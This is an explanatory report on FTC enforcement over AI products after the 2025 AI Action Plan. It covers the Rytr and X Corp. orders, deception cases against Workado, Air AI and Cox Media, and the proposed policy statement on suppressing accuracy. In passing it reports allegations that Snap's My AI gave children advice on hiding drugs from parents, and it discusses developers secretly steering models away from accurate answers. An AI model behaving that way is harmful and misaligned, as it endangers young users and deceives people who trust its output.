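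In January 2026, the case page for the FTC's order against Rite Aid still described the ban on face recognition as in force. The Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025) had reported in October 2025 that the chain, which first filed for bankruptcy two years earlier, had shut its last stores. With the stores closed, the ban no longer directly burdened anyone's innovation, and the commissioners had little reason to revisit it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that they approve of it. A similar order against a retailer that is still open and wants to use the technology would be a better test of their views.

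### Microsoft, OpenAI and Snap

Three matters from the Biden years became public before the FTC had finished with them, so they are the best-known candidates for review under the directive's provision on investigations. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that the investigation was continuing under Ferguson. That was before the Action Plan, but the change of chairman had not by itself ended the investigation. The directive is not limited to consumer protection, so it could also cover an antitrust theory.

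The OpenAI inquiry became public in July 2023, when the Washington Post published the FTC's demand for documents. The agency was investigating whether the company had mishandled personal data and whether ChatGPT had harmed people by making false statements about them. The second question is more relevant to the directive. If a developer were liable under Section 5 whenever its model produced a damaging false statement, that theory would apply to every company that makes a chatbot. A narrower case, based on what OpenAI told users about accuracy or security, would resemble the deception cases that Ferguson supported. The FTC has not said publicly which theory, if any, it adopted.

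The FTC went further with Snap, announcing on 16 January 2025 that it had referred a complaint about the company's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. It does not usually disclose such referrals. The three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral, and the two Republicans did not take part. Ferguson objected that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. Outsiders cannot judge whether he was right because the FTC did not publish the complaint. The referral left the Justice Department to decide whether to sue.

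OpenAI and Snap have since had to answer questions in an FTC study of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Mufarrige said the study would make companies' practices more transparent "without depressing innovation in AI". The FTC is using the study to collect information, without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the study does not show whether the older matters are still open.

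### How many orders the review has changed

A search of FTC records found only one order, Rytr's, that the commissioners changed while citing the Action Plan as a reason. Mintz (2026) called the change the first action under the directive, and DiResta's survey, published in August 2026, discusses no other order that the FTC has set aside. The search also found no announcement that the FTC had closed an investigation because of the plan, though the agency could have done so without announcing it.

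One company has tried to become the second to have its order lifted. On 15 May 2026 X Corp., formerly Twitter, asked the FTC to cancel a 2022 order or end it by the close of 2026. The order dates from Khan's time as chair but did not involve AI. The FTC had accused Twitter of targeting advertisements with email addresses and phone numbers that people gave for account security. Twitter paid a $150 million penalty and accepted twenty years of privacy and security duties, with regular outside assessments.

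X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026) makes four arguments, the last of which concerns AI. The company first says that it has new owners and managers, that other laws already require the same protections, and that regulators could use the order to pressure a platform over speech. It then points to its ties with the AI developer xAI and argues that the order diverts engineers from innovation to paperwork, and that this is the kind of burden the Action Plan was meant to address. It says compliance has cost close to $17 million so far, or about $4 million a year.

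Zweifel-Keegan had expected big technology companies to use the directive this way. The claim is also much broader than Rytr's, because nearly every large technology company now develops AI or has a partner that does. If a connection of this kind were enough, most privacy orders in the industry would be open to challenge. X seems to have anticipated this concern. In a footnote to its petition, X tells the commissioners that they could release it without reconsidering the order against Meta, whose conduct it calls far worse.

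The FTC (2026) took public comments until 2 July. According to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026), privacy groups opposed the petition and twelve states led by Iowa supported it. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) released on 22 July, senators replied that if X's argument succeeded, a company could escape any order by changing its name. They also rejected X's point about AI development. *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (Villafranco, 2026), from the law firm Kelley Drye, made a more modest case for relief. It questioned the FTC's practice of making administrative orders last twenty years, which the agency has not seriously reconsidered in decades. That criticism applies to companies in every industry and does not depend on the Action Plan.

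X also disputes the original charge, citing California courts that found Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the practice. If the commissioners agreed, they could follow the Rytr decision and cancel the order because there was no violation. If they disagreed, they would have to decide whether a burden on AI is reason enough to cancel an order with a sound legal basis, a question the Rytr decision left open. The FTC's rules gave them 120 days from the filing to decide, until 12 September 2026. If they granted the petition on AI grounds, the count would rise to two.

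## What the FTC did next, and who predicted it

In the weeks after the Action Plan came out, lawyers and advocacy groups made several other predictions about the review directive, and most expected consumers to lose some protection. On the day the plan was published, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) warned in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that the directive, "interpreted broadly", would undermine the FTC's authority by putting business interests ahead of consumer protection. EPIC described the review as covering only enforcement under Biden, but the part of the directive about orders covers any year.

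Leah Frazier, a former FTC attorney, told MIT Technology Review that she expected few, if any, cases about how companies deploy AI, a prediction that is easier to check. On that view, the FTC would keep suing companies that lie about their AI products but would be unlikely to bring another case like the one against Rite Aid.

Law firms mostly tried to predict how far the review would go. Mintz's *Does Trump's AI Action Plan Handcuff the FTC and Antitrust Enforcement?* (2025) warned that the review "could unwind consumer protections" against deceptive AI tools, privacy risks and anti-competitive behaviour. Reed Smith thought a comprehensive review would probably start soon, because the FTC had so far "strictly complied" with the administration's recommendations. Mithal, the former FTC official, told Bloomberg Law that the review was another "signal of AI deregulation at the federal level".

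Few of the plan's many admirers seem to have defended this item. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised the plan's "light-touch, pro-innovation policy culture" without mentioning the FTC. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* (2025) did not mention it either, and expressed concern that the plan gave federal agencies broad discretion to reward or penalise states on political grounds. The closest thing to a defence of the directive is the argument that Ferguson and several trade groups made against the Rytr order in 2024, before the plan was published.

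Mintz warned of an unwinding, but so far the FTC has unwound only Rytr's order. If the FTC carried out the comprehensive review that Reed Smith expected, it has published no result besides the Rytr decision. EPIC's warning depended on a broad reading of the directive, and the commissioners have not adopted that reading in any public decision. They would come close to adopting it if they accepted X Corp.'s argument that a privacy order should end because it slows AI development.

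### New cases about false claims

The cases the FTC pursued under Ferguson are the best test of Frazier's prediction. In April 2025 the agency accused Workado of exaggerating how well its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from a chatbot's. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said testing had found only 53% on general text, little better than guessing. According to DiResta, the company claimed to have developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model mainly suited academic writing. The agency made its order final in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan came out. The order forbids false or unsupported claims but allows the company to keep selling the detector.

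A bad detector can also hurt people who never bought it, such as a student whom a teacher wrongly accuses of cheating. The FTC's charges concerned only what Workado had told its customers.

The case against Air AI was closer to the online-shop schemes in Operation AI Comply. Air AI sold conversational AI and related business opportunities to entrepreneurs and small firms. The FTC alleged that it had misled them about how much they would earn, how well the product worked and whether they could get refunds. The proposed order would ban the company and its operators from selling business opportunities and impose an $18 million judgment. Customers may recover less than that, because the FTC often suspends part of a judgment when defendants cannot pay, as it did with FBA Machine.

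One of the new cases concerned an advertising service called "Active Listening". Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told businesses that, with people's consent, the service used AI to pick up conversations from their smart devices and aim local advertisements at them. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and that the firms were buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. On 27 August 2026 the FTC (2026) announced final orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000 in total, of which Cox owes $880,000.

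If the service had worked as advertised, it would have raised a serious privacy question. The FTC did not have to address that question, because the firms had only falsely claimed to eavesdrop. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the present commissioners would treat a company that really did record conversations to sell advertising.

These three cases fit Frazier's prediction, since none concerns harm from how somebody used an AI system. DiResta describes the same pattern as a "dual approach", in which the FTC pursues false claims about AI but has cut back on enforcement over what AI products do. But the pattern is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because Khan's FTC also brought mostly deception cases and few like Rite Aid. If the FTC brings such a case only once every year or two, it could bring none for most of Ferguson's time as chairman without having changed its policy.

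### Children, chatbots and a new investigation

Chatbots that talk to children are a better test, because the FTC had a case against Snap nearly ready when Ferguson took over. The complaint is still secret, but Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, describes similar complaints from Utah, Texas and Arkansas. The states alleged that Snap had presented its My AI chatbot as safe and age-appropriate, although it would give advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent.

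Kevin Moriarty, a former adviser to Khan, argues that allegations like these make an ordinary deception case because Snap made a false claim about its product. If the FTC's complaint was similar, it is hard to see why Ferguson supported the case against Evolv's weapons scanners and opposed this one. Moriarty concedes that there may be a good explanation. Ferguson raised the First Amendment, but he also said the complaint misread Section 5, which suggests that the FTC's theory went further than the states'.

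States have since gone further than the FTC. *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (Scripps News, October 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general were suing the company for financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. A search found no comparable FTC lawsuit against OpenAI or the maker of a companion chatbot, though the agency has been studying such products since 2025.

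The FTC may now be moving in the same direction. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS News and ABC News, says the agency opened the investigation in the summer and is looking for unfair or deceptive acts. The agency plans to request information from the companies and from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Neither news organisation specified the conduct that the FTC is examining.

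The review directive covers only investigations that began under Biden, so it does not restrict this one. The outcome could still prove Frazier wrong. If the FTC charged a company with unfairness for releasing a dangerous model, the case would concern deployment and be more ambitious than Rite Aid. If it only accused a company of overstating its safety precautions, the case would resemble those against Workado and Evolv.

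### The removed posts and an order about state laws

In October 2025, Wired reported that the FTC had also removed several posts about AI that its staff had published while Khan was chair. One described harms such as fraud and illegal discrimination. Another discussed the benefits of models whose weights anyone can download, which the Action Plan encourages. Its removal suggests that the FTC was clearing out Khan's work more than it was applying the plan. Staff posts are not binding, so removing them changed no company's legal duties, but businesses had used them to help predict how the agency would apply Section 5.

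A much larger change began on 11 December 2025, eleven days before the Rytr decision, when Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI in fifty different ways, but in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump used the order to pursue the same goal through federal agencies. He gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when Section 5 preempts, or overrides, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

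TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, wrote to the commissioners the day before the deadline. It doubted that they had enough case law to base a policy statement on. The FTC's earlier policy statements on unfairness and deception had summarised decided cases, but its website listed only thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI, and none seemed to have led to a ruling on the merits. TechFreedom also asked for public comment, and reminded Ferguson that he had complained in 2024 that agencies go too far when they use policy statements to announce "de facto rules".

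The FTC missed the deadline by nearly four months, even though this time it had a formal order from the president. It had acted on the Action Plan's recommendation within five months, though that recommendation had no deadline. The proposal appeared on 1 July 2026, and the two commissioners invited comments on it, as TechFreedom had asked.

### The theory of suppressed accuracy

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that deliberately steer a model away from the most accurate answer. The FTC argues that when AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, they implicitly promise that a system will give the best answer it can within its technical limits. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue some other goal misleads them,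 which can be deception under Section 5.

*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the FTC's examples. A developer might train a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices", or change answers because of public pressure or because a state law requires it. Under the FTC's theory, the motive does not matter. The FTC also cites one developer's finding that, more than 90% of the time, users accept a system's output without checking it. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) noted that all but one of the examples were hypothetical.

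Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits, generally do not raise the same concern. A company could still be liable if it misrepresented how often they happen.

A company can avoid liability by telling users that its system puts another goal ahead of what they ask for. The disclosure has to be clear and prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service is insufficient. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) adds that the company must repeat the disclosure. Steptoe found little guidance on what would be enough in practice. Adequate disclosure is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot because its developer balances accuracy against many other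 goals, and a notice listing them all would be too long for most people to read.

The disclosure remedy also weakens the argument against state laws. The FTC's example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said pushes companies to alter outputs that might have discriminatory effects. The agency argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the agency has to show a conflict. The clearest conflict is when a company cannot obey both laws, but a company could follow Colorado's law and satisfy the FTC by telling its users so.

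The remaining kind of conflict is looser and arises when a state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. Moriarty points out that Ferguson, as Virginia's solicitor general, called this "an incoherent doctrine". Perhaps for that reason, the FTC did not say that Section 5 overrides any particular law. Colorado, whose law Trump's order criticised, had also replaced that law in May 2026 with a version that relies on existing civil rights laws to define discrimination. The proposal therefore does little of what the president asked for, and its main effect would be on AI companies.

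### Whether the statement widens the FTC's power

Moriarty argues that the FTC has ended up with an aggressive theory for regulating AI while trying to reduce regulation. If marketing a chatbot as a helpful tool implies a promise of accuracy, it may imply other promises too. Users might reasonably expect a chatbot to keep their data secure, use that data only for the purpose they shared it for, and recommend products without favouring advertisers. A future commission could treat any of these expectations as an implied claim and sue a company that did not meet it.

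The FTC has resisted this kind of reasoning before. In *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, its staff argued that selling a product implies it is reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to call the company's silence deceptive, because that would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". They relied on unfairness instead, which requires proof of substantial injury. Moriarty suspects that Ferguson avoided unfairness in the AI statement because he is sceptical of injuries that are hard to measure.

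A search found no direct reply from the FTC to this objection, but its proposal offers grounds for one. It says AI companies are not exempt from Section 5, as Khan and Ferguson both said about Operation AI Comply. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) likewise describes the statement as applying the existing test for deception without adding obligations. The FTC could also argue that one national standard would burden companies less than fifty state standards would. Ferguson presented the proposal as a way to advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

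The proposal is also compatible in principle with the Rytr decision, in which the commissioners refused to hold a company responsible for what its customers might tell other people. Under the new theory, a company would be responsible for what it had led its own customers to believe.

The Rytr decision and the new proposal are harder to reconcile on evidence and on burden. The commissioners set aside the Rytr order partly because the complaint did not connect the company's tool to any published review. In the new proposal, they use the industry's marketing to infer what AI users in general expect. The finding that people rarely check answers shows that they trust chatbots and that steering could do real damage, but it does not show what they believe about a developer's goals. The commissioners also set aside the Rytr order because it burdened innovation. Deception cases do not weigh benefits,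 so such a burden would be legally irrelevant under the theory they now propose.

Free-market groups that might have welcomed the attack on state laws had mixed views of it. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute agreed that the growing number of state laws was a problem, but said the statement risked opening "a real Pandora's Box". The institute did not want a federal agency to police speech by deciding which outputs were ideologically distorted. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) took a similar position in a public comment for the Cato Institute.

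Others wanted the FTC to drop the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objected that the FTC had not identified a single deceived consumer. It compared the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit advertisements for sugary food on children's television, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

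Moriarty's reading resolves part of the free speech objection, because a company could make its chatbot as partisan as it liked as long as it did not lead users to expect otherwise. But to prove that a company had distorted an answer, the FTC would often have to say what the accurate answer was. It could avoid this only with other evidence, such as internal documents showing that the developer had knowingly given up accuracy for another goal.

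Civil rights and consumer groups objected to the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* said this contradicted more than a decade of research. For example, a lending model that underrates reliable borrowers from one group becomes more accurate when the lender corrects the error. In other cases, reducing bias does lower accuracy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. Frazier worked at the Lawyers' Committee when she made her prediction.

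The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, was closer to the FTC's view. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), it argued that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical questions.

Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and a search found no final version published by early December. Even a final statement would not bind a court. The FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had made the implied promise and that the promise was material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers.
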